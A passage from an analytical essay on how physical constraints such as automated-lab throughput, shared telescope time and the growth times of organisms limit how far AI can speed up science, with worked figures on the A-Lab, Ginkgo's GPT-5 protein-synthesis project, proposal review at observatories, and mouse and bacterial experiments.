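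Some of this skill should carry over to laboratories that work with chemicals and cells. A good planner in any field avoids tests whose results are already predictable, includes the right controls and stops when the answer is clear. But good choices help more in AI research, because researchers can try an idea on a small model before paying for a large one, and can stop a failing run halfway and use the chips for something else. A biologist who abandons a mouse study halfway can't recover the money spent on the mice. Laboratory experiments also fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, such as a contaminated culture, so the planner learns less from each failure.

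The time between choosing an experiment and seeing its result also limits how often a planner can use earlier results to choose the next test. If a test run of an AI model takes an hour, a planner can do about 500 runs in three weeks and change course after each one. A cell biologist whose cultures take three weeks to grow gets one round of results in the same time. Growing 25 cultures at once allows 100 tests in twelve weeks, but the planner has only three chances to use what earlier tests showed.

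## How fast automated laboratories can be built

An AI planner that waits three weeks for each result needs either fewer experiments or more laboratory capacity. In an automated laboratory, machines run the experiments and software may choose the next one, so capacity depends much less on the number of people at the bench. Builders can install the machines in an existing room within months, but a new building takes years. People still do more of the work than the label "autonomous" suggests.

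### One round of experiments

The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley and Berkeley Lab, makes inorganic powders such as battery materials. Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company, runs a cloud laboratory, which customers operate over the internet. The table shows one round of work at each laboratory. Ginkgo's round is from a project with OpenAI.

| Step | A-Lab | Ginkgo's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
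| Planning | Models trained on published papers propose a recipe | GPT-5 designs plates with 384 tiny wells |
| Preparation | Robots mix powders in crucibles | Liquid handlers fill the wells |
| Reaction | Furnaces bake the powders | An incubator keeps the plates at 30°C, usually for 20 hours |
| Transport | Robot arms | Robot arms and a track between instruments |
| Measurement | X-ray diffraction | A reader measures how brightly each well glows |
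| Analysis and next choice | Software identifies the product and suggests a new recipe if the last one failed | GPT-5 interprets the data and designs the next plates |

People remain involved at nearly every step. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that Ginkgo's staff prepared and loaded the reagents and wrote all the instructions for the robots. When GPT-5 detected very different results from identical wells, the staff reformulated several solutions so that the machines could dispense them accurately. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop work overnight. The system then alerts a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem from bed, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*.

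New kinds of experiment need more human work than repeats of old ones. *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026) calls setting up an experiment on a laboratory robot "surprisingly slow" and describes an AI system that translates scientists' goals into the robot's language. Materials that react with air need sealed equipment. A newer version of the A-Lab can make these materials, but its measurements are only semi-automated, according to *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel* (2026).

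AI may take over some of this engineering. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues had AI agents write the controls and develop the robot skills for making quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow. The robots completed a 96-well experiment in 19 stages, while researchers set the goals and approved the plans. The team has not yet tested whether reusing these skills reduces the engineering work for the next experiment.

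### What sets the pace

A production line is only as fast as its slowest station. If station i holds c samples at once and keeps each one for a time t, then

$$\text{throughput} = \min_i \frac{c_i}{t_i}$$

while the latency is at least the sum of all the times. The figures below are for an imaginary powder laboratory running day and night.

| Station | Samples at once | Time per sample | Most samples per day |
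|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing and mixing | 1 | 15 minutes | 96 |
| Furnaces | 32 | 12 hours | 64 |
| Grinding | 1 | 12 minutes | 120 |
| X-ray scanner | 1 | 20 minutes | 72 |

The furnaces limit this laboratory to 64 samples a day. Doubling the number of furnaces raises output by only an eighth, to 72, because the scanner then becomes the limit. Each sample still takes about 13 hours.

Scientific American reports that the A-Lab runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Automation doesn't shorten the time a powder needs to bake, so the speedup must come from processing many samples at once and moving each to its next step without delay. Running around the clock instead of 40 hours a week accounts for a factor of about four.

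Laboratory robots must be very reliable to work through the night. If they make 500 moves a night and each move succeeds 99.8% of the time, only 37% of nights pass without a failure. Raising the success rate to 99.98% increases the share of nights without a failure to 90%.

People and preparation seem to have slowed the Ginkgo project more than chemistry did. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, although a plate usually spent only 20 hours in the incubator. Each round involved dozens of plates, and the laboratory was also serving other customers. When it was busy, plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. Without these delays, the laboratory could have run several times as many rounds in the same period, even with reactions no faster, and GPT-5 would have had more chances to learn from the results.

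### How many materials the A-Lab made

In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leeman and other outside chemists concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had found no new materials. They argued that the automated reading of the X-ray patterns was unreliable, and that the predicted structures put each element in its own place in the crystal. In real crystals different elements often share places, and many of the "new" compounds looked like known materials with this kind of disorder.

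In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand. They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake and confirmed 36 of the other 40 successes. The data for the remaining four were inconclusive. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. The corrected success rate is 63% (36 of 57 targets) instead of 71%. The lab still made about two confirmed compounds a day.

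The correction therefore changed the claim of discovery much more than the rate of production. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 research systems, proposes counting attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately, because a laboratory can attempt experiments faster without confirming more claims. The A-Lab's robots needed 17 days, but the dispute over what they had made lasted much longer. Better analysis software could shorten such disputes, though some would need a second kind of measurement, and so more equipment.

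### A 40% cheaper way to make protein

OpenAI and Ginkgo used GPT-5 to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports tests of more than 36,000 reaction mixtures on 580 plates. The cost of making a standard fluorescent protein fell to $422 a gram, from the lowest previously published cost of $698.

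The new mixture saves money because it costs about $1,280 a litre instead of $1,676 and yields 27% more protein. More than four-fifths of the saving per litre comes from using less cell extract and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. Ginkgo's standard procedure put the same reduced amounts of both into each reaction, so GPT-5 did not find that saving by itself. It found cheaper chemicals and combinations that gave a high yield with less extract.

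People also contributed to the higher yield. Before the fourth round, Ginkgo's staff improved the extract and changed the DNA, while GPT-5 received internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper reporting the record yield. Results then improved sharply, but because these changes were made together, nobody can say how much each contributed. The benchmark yield also comes from another group's paper and was not measured with Ginkgo's improved extract.

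The recipe may need more work for other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried it on twelve others, and a standard test detected six of them, while a more sensitive test detected nine. The project is good evidence that a language model can direct thousands of useful experiments with few errors, since only two of 480 plates had serious design flaws. It is weaker evidence about how much language models speed up science, because no human team tried the same task with the same robots.

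### Working laboratories and planned ones

Investors have put large sums into companies that combine AI with their own laboratories. Lila Sciences had raised $550 million by October 2025 and leased 235,500 square feet in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025). Lila's chief technology officer, Andrew Beam, told Scientific American that intelligence, not throughput, limits most Nobel-level discoveries. Lila also uses its laboratory results to train its models, according to Sacra's *Lila Sciences*, which may explain why it is building such a large laboratory despite Beam's view.

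Periodic Labs, which is looking for new superconductors, has raised $300 million and had 64 employees in September 2026, according to Maini, an editor at Contrary Research. *Investing in Periodic Labs*, by a16z, one of Periodic's investors, says the company is building laboratories where robots mix and heat powders. Bloomberg's *Medra Raises $52 Million to Speed Drug Discovery With AI Robots* (2025) says Medra had raised $63 million by December 2025, most of it for what the company says will be one of the largest autonomous laboratories in the United States.

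Google DeepMind (2025) announced plans to open a materials laboratory in Britain in 2026 that would make and test hundreds of materials a day. If it reaches that rate, it will be much faster than the A-Lab was in its first 17 days, although materials still have to be confirmed after they are made. The company did not disclose the laboratory's budget or staff numbers, according to Invezz's *Google DeepMind expands UK science push with new AI research lab* (2025).

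The main American public programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to link AI systems with the instruments of the 17 national laboratories. It includes a network of automated laboratories shared by four of these laboratories (PNNL, 2026). As a contribution to the mission, the US National Science Foundation is giving 20 teams $380 million over four years to set up laboratories that scientists can program remotely. The Astera Institute, a philanthropic organisation, is adding about $20 million.

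| Builder | In operation | Planned or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | AMP2, with 18 devices, since December 2025 | M2PC, with over 100 instruments, due to open in 2029 |
| Lila Sciences | A first site that had run hundreds of thousands of experiments by October 2025 | A 200,000-square-foot site, under construction in mid-2026 and due to open by September |
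| Google DeepMind | None when it announced its plans in December 2025 | A UK laboratory, due in 2026 |

These sums are small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that AI companies spend on data centres. Lila, Periodic and Medra have together raised about $0.9 billion, and some of it will pay for computing and staff. NSF's programme comes to $95 million a year, which is less than 3% of what American universities spend on equipment.

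New public money for automation may also replace other research spending. The DOE Office of Science's *FY 2027 Request Narrative BER* asks for $396 million for the energy department's biological and environmental research programme, $458 million less than in 2026, while giving priority to AI and automated experiments. If Congress agreed, the programme would lose more than half its budget, and some of its laboratories could become more automated while doing less research in total.

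### The time and cost of one facility

AMP2 and its successor M2PC, both designed to study microbes, show why building an automated laboratory can take anywhere from months to years. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Accelerating Microbial Research for the Bioeconomy with the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory* (2025) announced a $4.66 million contract for AMP2 in July 2025, and the energy secretary commissioned it that December. *AI takes center stage in PNNL's new biotech lab* (Visick, 2025) reports that AMP2 fits into 1,800 square feet at an existing institution and that outside researchers can apply to use it from 2027.

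M2PC needs a new building. EMSL's *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC)* gives its timetable: approval in the 2024 fiscal year, contracts in November 2025, groundbreaking in October 2026 and the first users in 2029. The whole process takes between four and six years. At least a year passed between approval and the first contracts, and faster robots would not have shortened that wait.

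Ginkgo's contract for M2PC is worth $47 million, Visick reports. ConstructConnect, which lists building projects, gives a ceiling of $30 million for the building contract and a target of handover by May 2028. At that ceiling, the two contracts come to about $770,000 per instrument if M2PC has 100 instruments, compared with $260,000 per device at AMP2. Anyone who wants many automated laboratories soon would do better to equip existing rooms first, as long as suitable rooms are available.

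The cost of an experiment depends heavily on how busy the machines are. Suppose a laboratory buys $4.66 million of equipment that loses 15% of its value a year, and employs two people, the same number that run a smaller, $1 million automated laboratory described in Scientific American. If each person costs $200,000 a year including overheads, the equipment and staff together cost about $1.1 million a year. If the laboratory tests reaction mixtures at the average pace of the Ginkgo project, about 59,000 a year with four wells for each, each mixture costs about $19 before supplies. At ten times that pace, each would cost about $1.90.

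The reaction liquid for four wells costs about 13 cents at the old published price. Plates and other disposables add to that, and Smith and colleagues say supplies cost more than staff in autonomous laboratories. But the equipment costs the same whether or not anyone uses it, so an AI system that always has another worthwhile experiment ready could lower the cost per experiment by keeping the machines busy.

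### Instrument sales and AI chips

Sales of instruments have grown far more slowly than the computing power of new AI chips, which grows 2.5-fold a year. According to its annual reports, Thermo Fisher Scientific, the largest supplier of laboratory equipment, sold $6.6 billion of analytical instruments in 2022 and $7.5 billion in 2024, growth of about 6% a year. American universities' equipment purchases grew just under 4% a year between 2010 and 2024.

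This gap shows that laboratories are being re-equipped far more slowly than AI is advancing, but it doesn't show how fast they could be. Equipment makers sell what customers order, and research budgets have grown slowly. When demand jumped in the pandemic, supply rose too. Sales at Thermo Fisher's life-sciences division, which makes machines and chemicals for virus tests, rose from $6.9 billion in 2019 to $12.2 billion in 2020. Much of that increase came from test kits, which are easier to mass-produce than electron microscopes, so it is an optimistic guide to how fast production of instruments in general could grow.

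The comparison also uses spending for laboratory instruments but computing power for chips. Chips have become much more powerful for their price, so spending on them has grown more slowly than their computing power. A fair comparison would include what new instruments can measure.

### What happened to DNA sequencing

Sequencing is the best example of a measurement that improved as fast as computing, and for a few years faster. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001, $7 million in late 2007, under $8,000 in late 2011 and about $500 in 2022. On average, a dollar bought about 1.8 times as much sequencing each year as the year before over the whole period, and more than five times as much between 2007 and 2011.

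If spending grows 5% a year and each dollar buys 1.8 times as much as the year before, output grows about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate it rises tenfold in under four years, compared with 47 years if only spending grows. In the earlier calculation, physical inputs had to grow 68% a year to achieve a century of progress in ten years. Sequencing grew faster than that for two decades, without an enormous increase in the number of machines.

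The steep fall in DNA sequencing costs began when laboratories replaced machines that read 96 pieces of DNA at once with machines that read millions, and later billions, on a small glass surface. Each reaction became so small that it used almost no reagent, and one camera could record them all. Other measurements can become cheaper in the same way if scientists need only information from each sample, rather than a usable amount of material, and can read many samples at once.

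Biologists could measure gene activity in only a handful of single cells in 2009, but by 2017 one experiment could cover more than 100,000, partly because the method uses the same machines as DNA sequencing. Automated microscopy also runs at a large scale. Scientific American reports that Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on plates with 1,536 wells. If each well counts as one experiment, that is about 1,400 plates a week.

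Automation has so far lagged in powder chemistry. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) finds that it is still hard to scale where materials need high temperatures or several processing steps. Determining a protein's structure by experiment also remains expensive, although much better detectors have made electron microscopes far more useful for this work.

Even a large improvement in one instrument can leave a study's other costs unchanged. Suppose that in 2011 a medical study spent $8,000 per patient on sequencing and $2,000 on finding the patient, taking samples and recording what happened. If sequencing falls to $500 and the other costs stay the same, the study costs $2,500 per patient instead of $10,000. The same budget then pays for only four times as many patients, even though sequencing costs one-sixteenth as much.

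## Telescopes, beamlines and colliders with more applicants than time

A genetics laboratory that needs more sequencing can buy another sequencer, but astronomers who need the James Webb Space Telescope have to compete for time on the only one. Particle physicists share the Large Hadron Collider, and many chemists and biologists share a few large X-ray sources. The usual measure of crowding is oversubscription, the time requested divided by the time available, which reached 12.5 at the Webb telescope in 2026. AI can help scientists write many more proposals, but the proposals compete for the same hours.

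### How a facility awards its hours

Public facilities usually don't charge scientists who will publish their results, and choose among them by peer review. Applicants for time on the Webb telescope explain in a few pages what they want to observe and why, and enter the targets and exposures into a planning program. Reviewers don't know who the applicants are. According to *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026), about 550 astronomers judged 2,855 proposals for the year that began in July 2026. Reviewers graded most of the proposals that asked for 20 hours or less without meeting. Panels graded the larger ones, then met to discuss the top 30% to 35% and grade them again.

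Each panel starts with a share of the hours that matches its share of the time requested. Once proposals are easy to write, a field could gain hours just by submitting more of them. If planet researchers make a quarter of all requests and then double theirs while other fields' requests stay the same, their panels' starting share rises from 25% to 40% of the hours, even if the new proposals are no better than the old ones.

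The process is also slow. The deadline was in October 2025, the results came out in March 2026, and observations run from July 2026 to June 2027, so applicants wait about nine to twenty months after the deadline for data. The next round will be just as slow, according to the timetable from the Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs the telescope's science programme (STScI, 2026). An AI system that produces a good idea a week after the deadline must normally wait a year to propose it. Some observatories offer a quicker route. The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs the Very Large Telescope in Chile, took its first fast-track proposals in June 2026 for observations from September.

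Telescope time does not grow with the number of applicants. A year has 8,760 hours, and the Webb telescope offered about 8,000 of them. According to STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates*, the next round will offer 7,700, so that fewer programmes run over into the following year. ALMA, an array of radio antennas in Chile, offered 4,300 hours on its main antennas in both 2022 and 2026. ALMA's observing calendar leaves February free for maintenance, according to KASI (2026), a Korean partner institute. Better upkeep could recover some time. ALMA lost more than 200 hours to power cuts in one observing year, about 5% of what it offers (Milam, 2025, *ASAC Fall 2025 Report*).

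An upgrade can make each hour more productive. ALMA's engineers plan to widen the range of frequencies the array records at once, eventually fourfold, so one observation could sometimes replace several. ALMA's scientific advisers still expect oversubscription to rise after the upgrade (Sagawa 2026, *ASAC March 2026 Report*). They give no reason, but better data would presumably attract more proposals. One way of installing the new equipment would also close the array for a period that is not yet known.

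A synchrotron sends X-rays to dozens of experimental stations, called beamlines, around one ring at once, while an X-ray laser can supply only a few. In Physics Today's *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (2024), Mike Dunne described the Linac Coherent Light Source, an X-ray laser in California that he headed, as highly oversubscribed. Researchers also compete for electron microscopes at national centres, but those centres are easier to expand because they can buy another microscope of a standard model, whereas a synchrotron with a full ring has no room for another beamline.

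### Demand since ChatGPT

The table gives the latest rounds at three observatories, with ALMA's previous round for comparison.

| Facility and year of the decision or call | Hours requested | Hours available | Oversubscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb telescope, 2026 | 99,782 | 8,009 | 12.5 |
| ALMA, 2026 | 37,474 | 4,300 | 8.7 |
| ALMA, 2025 | 30,062 | 4,300 | 7.0 |
| ESO fast track, 2026 | 1,970 | 460 | 4.3 |

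The ALMA figures come from the Joint ALMA Observatory's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026) and *Cycle 12 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2025), and the fast-track figures come from ESO (2026). *Physics Today* reports that the Webb telescope's oversubscription rate was about nine in 2024.

Telescope applications provide only weak evidence that AI writing tools caused the rise in proposals. Astronomers sent 1,173 proposals to the Webb telescope in its first round, 2,377 in its fourth and about 2,900 in its fifth, according to Universe Today's *Demand for JWST's Observational Time Hits A New Peak*. Between the fourth and fifth rounds, the number of scientists leading proposals grew by almost 17%, as STScI's *Researchers Submit Record Number of Ambitious Proposals for Webb's Fifth Year* reports. The number of proposals grew by 23%, so each leader submitted only about 5% more on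 average. AI may have encouraged some of the newcomers to apply, but a new telescope's success also attracts applicants.

Demand for ALMA has not closely followed the spread of chatbots either. In 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, ALMA received slightly fewer proposals than the year before. In 2026 the number of proposals rose by 12% and the hours requested rose by 25%. Language models had improved by then, but ALMA had also begun to offer a new band of frequencies, which gave astronomers another reason to apply. Allegro's *Time requested by Cycle* lists 27,912 hours requested in 2022, and demand has grown by about a third since then.

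The largest jump in applications is misleading because the call covered a longer observing period than the one before. ESO (2025) received 1,285 proposals in its autumn call, about 40% more than usual, and the time requested roughly doubled. This was ESO's first call for a whole year of observations. The previous call covered seven months and drew 913 proposals, as ESO (2025) had reported that spring. Proposals per month of observing therefore fell from 130 to 107.

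Nazari, Jerabkova and Patat (2025) surveyed 827 users of ESO's telescopes and found that 20% to 30% used language models to prepare proposals, and about 3% to review them. Applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). A rise at many funders at once suggests a common cause, so it is more telling than a rise in demand for one telescope, which may have causes specific to that telescope.

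Facilities have responded with rules for applicants and new ways to distribute reviews. Under STScI's *JWST Key Policies*, applicants must disclose their use of generative AI, and invented references or near-identical proposals can lead to disqualification. STScI has also moved many requests for 20 to 50 hours to reviewers who work without meeting as a panel, and may require applicants to review other people's proposals, as ALMA already does for nearly all its proposals. ALMA (2026) lets applicants use AI to refine and organise their text, but forbids reviewers to use it to judge proposals.

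The US National Institutes of Health limits applications directly, accepting at most six a year from each lead researcher, according to UIC's *NIH to Limit AI Use, Cap P.I. Grant Applications*. STScI has so far relied on persuasion, and warns that the researchers who submitted the most proposals in the latest round won nothing. This is weak evidence that mass submission fails, because at the average acceptance rate of 8.9%, someone who submitted ten proposals of average quality would have a 39% chance of winning nothing.

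### What more proposals buy

When reviewers have more proposals to choose from, the observations they select should be better. The table shows the average quality of the accepted proposals, in standard deviations above the average of all proposals. The calculation is the one used earlier for drug candidates, except that validity is now how well the reviewers' ranking matches real quality. The calculation assumes that all proposals request the same amount of time.

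| Applicants per place | Perfect judging | Validity 0.5 | Validity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.70 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 90 | 2.63 | 1.31 | 0.79 |
| 900 | 3.34 | 1.67 | 1.00 |

Receiving a hundred times as many proposals roughly doubles the advantage of the accepted ones. As with drug tests, better judging can improve the selection as much as a great many extra candidates would. With nine applicants per place, raising the validity from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the average of the accepted proposals to 1.36, which is slightly higher than it would be with ten times as many applicants and a validity of 0.5.

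Nobody knows how valid reviewers' rankings are, because astronomers seldom carry out the projects that reviewers reject. But the rankings depend on the review procedure. ALMA's panels used to discuss proposals after a first round of grading, and according to Milam, 34% of the final top tenth got there only because of that second stage. Now applicants review each other's proposals and can revise their grades after reading other reviewers' comments, and only 7% of the top tenth get there because of the second stage. The panels' discussions evidently affected who got time, though they may not have improved the choices.

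Extra proposals can make the selection worse. Each ALMA proposal gets about ten reviews. If those ten together have a validity of 0.5 and the reviewers make independent errors, a single review has a validity of 0.18. If the number of proposals rose tenfold and the number of reviews stayed the same, each proposal would get one review, and accepted proposals would average 0.47 standard deviations above the mean instead of 0.85. Observatories could limit the damage by discarding weak proposals after one reading and giving the rest more attention. The loss would also be smaller if reviewers shared the same prejudices, because ten reviews would then be not much better than one.

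If each of 18,000 ALMA proposals still received ten reviews, one round would require 180,000 reviews. At an hour each, that is about 100 years of full-time work for one person. The Webb telescope would need about 5,500 reviewers instead of 550, equal to three-quarters of the number of people named on proposals in the latest round (7,363).

The extra reviewing might still be worth it if a few observations matter far more than the rest. If each standard deviation of quality triples a project's scientific value, and the validity stays at 0.5, accepted projects are worth 4.1 times as much as a median one at nine applicants per place and 6.8 times as much at ninety. The telescope would produce about 64% more value from the same hours. A hundred person-years of reviewing, at $200,000 each, costs $20 million, probably less than getting the same gain by building and running more antennas. The harder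 problem is finding enough qualified astronomers who would rather review than do research.

AI could do some of the reviewing. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) presents language models as a cheaper and more consistent way to compare proposals. *AstroReview* (2025) describes a system in which several AI agents act as an expert panel and assess a telescope proposal for novelty, scientific merit and feasibility. Reviewers for ALMA and the Webb telescope could not use either approach under present rules, which forbid them to enter confidential proposals into such tools. Applicants with access to a similar model could also polish their proposals until it gave them a high score, which would make the score a less valid measure of merit.

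The arithmetic also depends on every proposal containing a separate idea. *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a study of 5,700 confidential American grant proposals and 131,000 awards that linked the use of language models to more generic ideas that often repeat earlier projects. If ninety applications per place contained only twenty distinct ideas, accepted proposals would average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean at a validity of 0.5, instead of 1.31, and most of the benefit of the extra proposals would be lost.

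### Using the same hours twice

People who expect better thinking to make up for scarce equipment can point out that one observation may serve many researchers. Observatories keep data in public archives, and astronomers often find uses for it that the original team did not have in mind. Since the mid-2000s, papers that use archived Hubble data have outnumbered those from the teams that requested the observations. Sagawa also reports that archival work makes up a high share of ALMA's publications.

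Most data from the Webb telescope become public after 12 months. In the latest round, 28% of the awarded hours had no waiting period, according to Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz. Astronomers can then use the data without applying for telescope time, though American researchers often want money to analyse them. Reviewers accepted only 24 of 231 proposals for archival research. Cheap AI labour would help most with archival research, which needs no new observations and often no large grant.

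The operators of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile photograph the southern sky repeatedly for ten years, and all teams work from the same images instead of each getting a few hours on the telescope. The operators publish alerts about changes in the sky within minutes. The full data go first to scientists in the United States and Chile and to partners elsewhere, and become public after two years. A million AI agents could search these images at once without delaying each other, much as all researchers can use existing designs at once in Romer's growth model.

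Astronomers can't use an archive to answer a question that needs a different wavelength, a longer exposure or a view of a stellar eruption that nobody observed. Rescher's argument about instruments also implies that ten times as much analysis of the same data should yield less than ten times as many findings.

Good archives can increase the demand for new observations, as good predictions sometimes do for experiments. Rubin may issue up to ten million alerts a night. To learn what a new point of light is, astronomers often need its spectrum, which they must get from another telescope. If one alert in 100,000 warranted an hour of follow-up, each night's alerts would require 100 telescope hours, or ten large telescopes observing for ten hours each. AI can help astronomers choose the most promising alerts, but they still need telescope time to take the spectra.

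Particle physicists will rely on old data for several years, because CERN shut down the Large Hadron Collider in mid-2026 for an upgrade that should last until about 2030. Much of the data from earlier runs still has to be analysed. But the collider's beams cross 40 million times a second, and the detectors store full data from only a few thousand of those crossings. The rest can't be recovered. Once the machine restarts, AI could get more from the same beam time by improving the choice of which crossings to keep.

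### Adding another telescope

A large facility approved today would do little for science in the next few years. American agencies began funding construction of the Rubin Observatory in Chile in 2014. It cost about $800 million and released its first images in June 2025. ESO approved construction of the Extremely Large Telescope, also in Chile, in 2014. Its cost has since reached about €1.5 billion, and its first light will not come before 2029.

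If a government approved another telescope of that size now and it took fifteen years to complete, it would open in 2041. By then, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter would have risen almost a million-fold at its present rate of growth. That growth surely can't last so long, but even a few more years of it would far outpace the supply of telescopes.

AI and robots could shorten some stages of construction more than others. The main mirror of the Extremely Large Telescope has 798 segments, and a second workshop could halve the time it takes to polish them. Adding workshops would do less to speed up the final alignment, because engineers must assemble the telescope before they can test it as a whole. A government could also order several copies of an existing design, which would save design time and shorten queues but wouldn't let astronomers see anything fainter or more distant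 than the original can.

New facilities also affect where research happens. Christian Helmers and Henry Overman (2017) studied the Diamond Light Source, a £380 million synchrotron that opened in Oxfordshire in 2007. Because scientific activity was already growing around Oxford, they compared the area with the runner-up site, near Manchester, rather than with the rest of Britain. They found that the synchrotron created a highly localised cluster of related research around it.

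The result shows that access to a large instrument can change what nearby scientists work on, but it doesn't measure how much the synchrotron added to British research as a whole, because some of the nearby work might otherwise have taken place elsewhere. It is a little surprising that distance mattered so much, since scientists anywhere in the country could apply for time. Those nearby may have benefited from easier visits and informal advice from the staff. Many users now post their samples to a synchrotron and control the beamline from their own desks, which may have weakened that advantage since the study.

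## How long experiments on living things take

Biologists have to wait for cells, plants and animals to grow, even when they don't share equipment the way astronomers share telescopes. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a 2024 response to Amodei's essay, McCarty argues that slow experiments are probably the greatest bottleneck in biology, because they limit how many ideas anyone can test. The gain from AI therefore depends on how much of a project is spent waiting and how much of that waiting researchers can avoid.

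### From minutes to decades

Under ideal conditions the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, while human cells divide about once a day, McCarty writes. Budding yeast takes 90 to 120 minutes, according to BioNumbers' *Typical population doubling time*. One cell becomes a billion after 30 doublings, which take ten hours at 20 minutes each and a month at one a day. Cloning, in which biologists insert a piece of DNA into cells that then copy it, takes up to a week because it has several steps that each take a few hours to a day.

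Experiments on whole organisms take longer. A mouse generation lasts about ten weeks, according to The Jackson Laboratory's *Project protocol*, including three weeks of pregnancy and three or four of suckling. *A roadmap for gene functional characterisation in crops with large genomes* reports that spring wheat needs at least four months per generation, and *Genomic interventions for sustainable agriculture* puts the time to develop and release a new crop variety at 10 to 15 years. Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026) write in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* that testing whether a drug lengthens the lives of mice takes three to four years. Proving that a drug lengthens human lives would take decades.

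| Process | Time | Successive rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning a gene in bacteria | Up to a week | 520 or more |
| Mouse generation | 10 weeks | 52 |
| Wheat generation | 4 months | 30 |
| Mouse lifespan study | 3 to 4 years | 2 or 3 |
| New crop variety | 10 to 15 years | 1 at most |

Growing human tissue outside the body doesn't necessarily make it develop faster. Brain organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells, need six to nine months to model the later stages of development, according to *Organoids-on-a-chip*. A Harvard team kept some alive for nearly six years and found that they matured at the pace of a human brain, according to NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026). The cells evidently keep a record of their age. When the team mixed cells from nine-month-old organoids with cells from 15-day-old ones, the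 older cells skipped early steps and in two weeks made cell types that normally appear after two months, according to The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule*.

The same project shows why slow experiments are hard to improve. The neurons began to lose their signals after about a year, so the team changed the culture fluid and grew a new set. When a fault takes a year to appear, finding out whether a fix works takes about another year.

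### One gene and a colony of mice

Suppose a biologist wants to know whether mice without a certain gene age more slowly. A specialist laboratory can produce the first edited mouse in about two months, according to Mayo Clinic's *CRISPR-Cas9 targeting*. But different cells in that mouse may carry different edits, so the biologist has to breed it with a normal mouse and check the pups. Ingenious Targeting Laboratory's *What Is The Mouse Knockout Timeline* gives six months for the whole process. Breeding enough mice for the study might take another four months.

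The mice then have to grow old. A common laboratory strain has a median lifespan of 28 to 30 months, according to *A Standardized Protocol for Mouse Longevity Studies in Preclinical Drug Development*, and researchers usually follow the mice until at least 90% have died. The thinking times in the next table are rough guesses.

| Stage | Thinking and writing | Waiting for mice |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the gene and planning the study | 4 months | |
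| Creating the edited line | | 6 months |
| Breeding enough mice | | 4 months |
| Following them through old age | | 42 months |
| Analysing the data, writing and answering reviewers | 8 months | |
| Total | 12 months | 52 months |

If AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would take 52 months instead of 64, so it would be 1.23 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, if thinking takes a fraction f of a project, removing all of it speeds the project up by

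$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

A project that is 40% thinking can become at most 1.67 times as fast.

Some delays come partly from thinking and partly from waiting. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing for six months until his laboratory discovered that a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. An AI system might have suspected the gasket sooner, but somebody would still have had to test it.

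### What decades of fast generations give

Thinking can take a much larger share of the time when the organisms grow quickly. In February 1988 Richard Lenski put *E. coli* into 12 flasks to watch them evolve. Every day the laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold, or about 6.6 generations. The bacteria reached 2,000 generations in under a year, but the first paper did not appear until December 1991, according to *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015). Lenski's team had to run competitions between old and new bacteria, analyse the data, write the paper and respond to reviewers. Growing the 2,000 generations took about 10 of the 46 months, so speeding up everything else could have made the project at most 4.6 times as fast. The true limit is lower, because the competitions also involved waiting for bacteria to grow.

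The experiment had passed 82,000 generations by late 2025. People, at 20 years a generation, would need more than 1.6 million years to match that. Yet some results took a long time. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) recounts that in 2003, after about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began to feed on citrate. The citrate had been in the medium all along, but *E. coli* normally can't eat it in these conditions.

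More flasks might have produced citrate eaters sooner, but doubling the number of flasks probably wouldn't have halved the wait. Lenski's laboratory freezes samples every 75 days, so Zachary Blount could restart evolution from many points in the past in thousands of populations. Bacteria from later samples were more likely to evolve the ability again, which suggests that they needed earlier mutations first. Extra flasks make each rare mutation more likely to appear somewhere, but a single line of descent still has to accumulate all of them.

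### Paying for parallel experiments

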